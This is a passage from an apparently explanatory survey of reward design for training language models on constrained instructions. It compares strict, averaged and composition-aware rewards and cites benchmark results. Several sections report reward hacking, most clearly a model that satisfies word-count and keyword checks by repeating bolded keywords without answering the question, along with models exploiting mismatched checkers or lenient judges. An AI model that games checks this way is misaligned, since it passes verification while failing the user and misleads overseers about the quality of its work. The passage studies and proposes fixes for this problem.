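| Formal email about the demo, five sentences | 3 of 4 | 0 | +1.41 |
| The same, with seven sentences | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
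| Informal email about the demo, five sentences | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "Should the email have five sentences or at least ten?" | 1 of 4 | 0 | −1.41 |

Under strict scoring, all four responses get a reward of 0, so the instruction wastes computing time. Under average scoring, training favors the response that drops one constraint without saying so and discourages the one that asks for clarification. RAIF's reward produces the same ranking because each response meets some but not all of the constraints.

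Strict scoring is harmless here only as long as the checkers are right. No correct answer exists, but if the two checkers split sentences differently, one of 16 answers could pass both sentence counts. It would be the only answer with a reward of 1, so its advantage would be +3.87, and the model would learn to exploit the mismatch between the checkers.

FiGV's threshold provides a second filter, because a contradictory instruction can't reach a perfect average. This filter is weaker when an instruction has more constraints. With one contradictory pair, the best possible score is 3/4 for four constraints and 9/10 for ten, so a threshold of 0.8 would remove the four-constraint instruction but could keep the ten-constraint one.

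*Replay Failures as Successes* could repair a contradiction by accident, because removing the constraint that the first response didn't meet leaves an instruction that can be satisfied and an email that satisfies it. But the method would still never teach the model to ask a question.

ImpRIF deliberately includes some training conversations in which the last user message contradicts an earlier instruction. A judge uses a rubric to decide whether the model handled the conflict properly. The rubric can reward a refusal, but its score is averaged with the scores for the ordinary constraints, so a refusal must also meet nearly all of those constraints to score as well as a response that ignores the conflict and meets them all. With five constraints and one rubric, the response that ignores the conflict gets 5/6, while a refusal that passes the rubric but meets only three constraints gets 4/6.

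The papers describe how they remove contradictions, but none appears to have measured how any that remain affect a model. The worked examples show the direction of the effect but not its size.

### Rewards that follow the composition

A flat average can also teach the wrong behavior when no constraints conflict. In the earlier shop chatbot example, the branch for broken goods has one constraint (a refund) and the branch for late parcels has three. For a late parcel, the correct reply satisfies only three of the four constraints. A reply that also offers a refund can satisfy all four, so a flat average rewards the chatbot for following both branches.

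LsrIF, by Ren and colleagues, uses a different rule for each composition:

- For And, the reward is the plain average.
- For a Selection, only the constraints in the correct branch count.
- For a Chain, each failed step multiplies the reward for every later step by a factor λ between 0 and 1.

If the first of three steps fails, the other two pass and λ is 0.5, the reward is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 1/3. A flat average would give 2/3, and ComplexBench's dependency aggregation would give 0 if both later steps depended on the first. LsrIF applies its reward rules to nested instructions from the innermost part outwards.

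Ren and colleagues trained DeepSeek's distilled 7B model with different parts of the method removed:

| Version | IFEval | CFBench | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.7 | 36.0 | 3.7 |
| Full method | 71.5 | 47.0 | 14.3 |
| Without the composition-aware reward | 67.6 | 42.0 | 10.7 |
| Without the penalty for later steps | 68.7 | 44.0 | 12.3 |
| Without branch selection | 67.9 | 44.0 | 11.3 |

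The composition-aware reward did better on all three tests, but none of them tests composition well. IFEval combines its constraints only with And, and for And, LsrIF's rule is the same as a flat average. The gain on IFEval could come from less misleading feedback on the other training examples, or partly from chance.

On ComplexBench, the full method raised the scores of six models by 0.3 to 6.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 66.1 to 70.0, while RAIF's 7B model scored 68.7 in the same test. The two methods used different data as well as different rewards. No published study has compared composition-aware and flat rewards on the same data and then tested the models on Chain or Selection instructions.

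### Passing the checks at the expense of the answer

Pyatkin and colleagues show that a model can learn to ignore a task when nothing checks whether it did the task. One prompt is a question about how much a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. The answer must have at least 972 words, use "interview" five times, include four other keywords and highlight at least six sections. After training, a model answered by repeating the five keywords in bold. This may well satisfy every listed constraint, but it doesn't mention flowers or prices.

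Training raised this kind of model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. Its score on AlpacaEval, which compares the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. A GPT-4.1 judge that was given the prompts without their constraints also preferred the answers the model gave before training.

To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second reward model that rates general quality. An answer that meets at least one constraint gains 1 point if its rating is above a threshold and loses 0.5 otherwise. If each constraint is worth 1 point, a useless answer that meets all five constraints gets 4.5. A good answer gets 5 if it meets four of them, but only 4 if it meets three. The added reward therefore helps only when a good answer already meets nearly all the constraints.

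With this reward, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but IFEval fell to 86.1 and IFBench to 30. Pyatkin and colleagues call the instruction-following results slightly lower, which seems to understate the drop on IFBench. The two setups sampled different numbers of answers per prompt, so the new reward may not explain the whole drop.

The UTU Team tried two other repairs for RAIF. One has the model imitate expert answers during reinforcement learning, so its writing doesn't drift too far. The other skips an instruction if every answer written with reasoning scores worse than the answers written without it. Removing both lowered FollowBench from 75.3 to 65.7 and CFBench from 65 to 47, but ComplexBench only from 77.4 to 76.3. Either repair alone kept the FollowBench score at about 75. The repairs help, but these scores don't directly measure how often the model exploited its checkers.

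VerIF also has a judge for semantic constraints, which may offer some protection. The AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0 for one of its models and fell only from 16.6 to 15.5 for the other. But judges can be exploited too. When Peng and colleagues used a judge for every constraint, rewards rose faster during training, but the final IFEval score was 81.7 instead of 84.5. They suspect the judge was easier to exploit than code.

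Selecting good answers seems less risky than rewarding them. FiGV only selects from a few answers the model would ordinarily write, whereas reinforcement learning can push a model towards answers it would almost never have written before. GPT-4 judged FiGV's highest-scoring answers better than unchecked ones in 54% of cases and worse in 34%.

Repairing one constraint at a time can cause similar trouble even without training. In *Divide-Verify-Refine*, a model breaks an instruction into constraints, and tools report what is wrong with the answer. The model then fixes one violation at a time until none remain or it runs out of attempts. The method saves a repair as an example for later if it satisfies the constraint being repaired, even if it breaks another. For example, it would save a repair that adds two missing bullet points but pushes the answer over the word limit.

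Zhang, Tang and colleagues report that *Divide-Verify-Refine* doubled Llama 3.1 8B's success rate on their own instructions. But Guo, Liu and colleagues found that the method lowered success rates on RECAST's test. On average, the share of cases in which Llama 3.1 8B met all the rule-based constraints fell from 11.4% to 7.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 10.6% to 6.5%. RECAST's instructions have many more constraints, so each repair to meet one has more chances to break another. The tools may also have suited these constraints less well.
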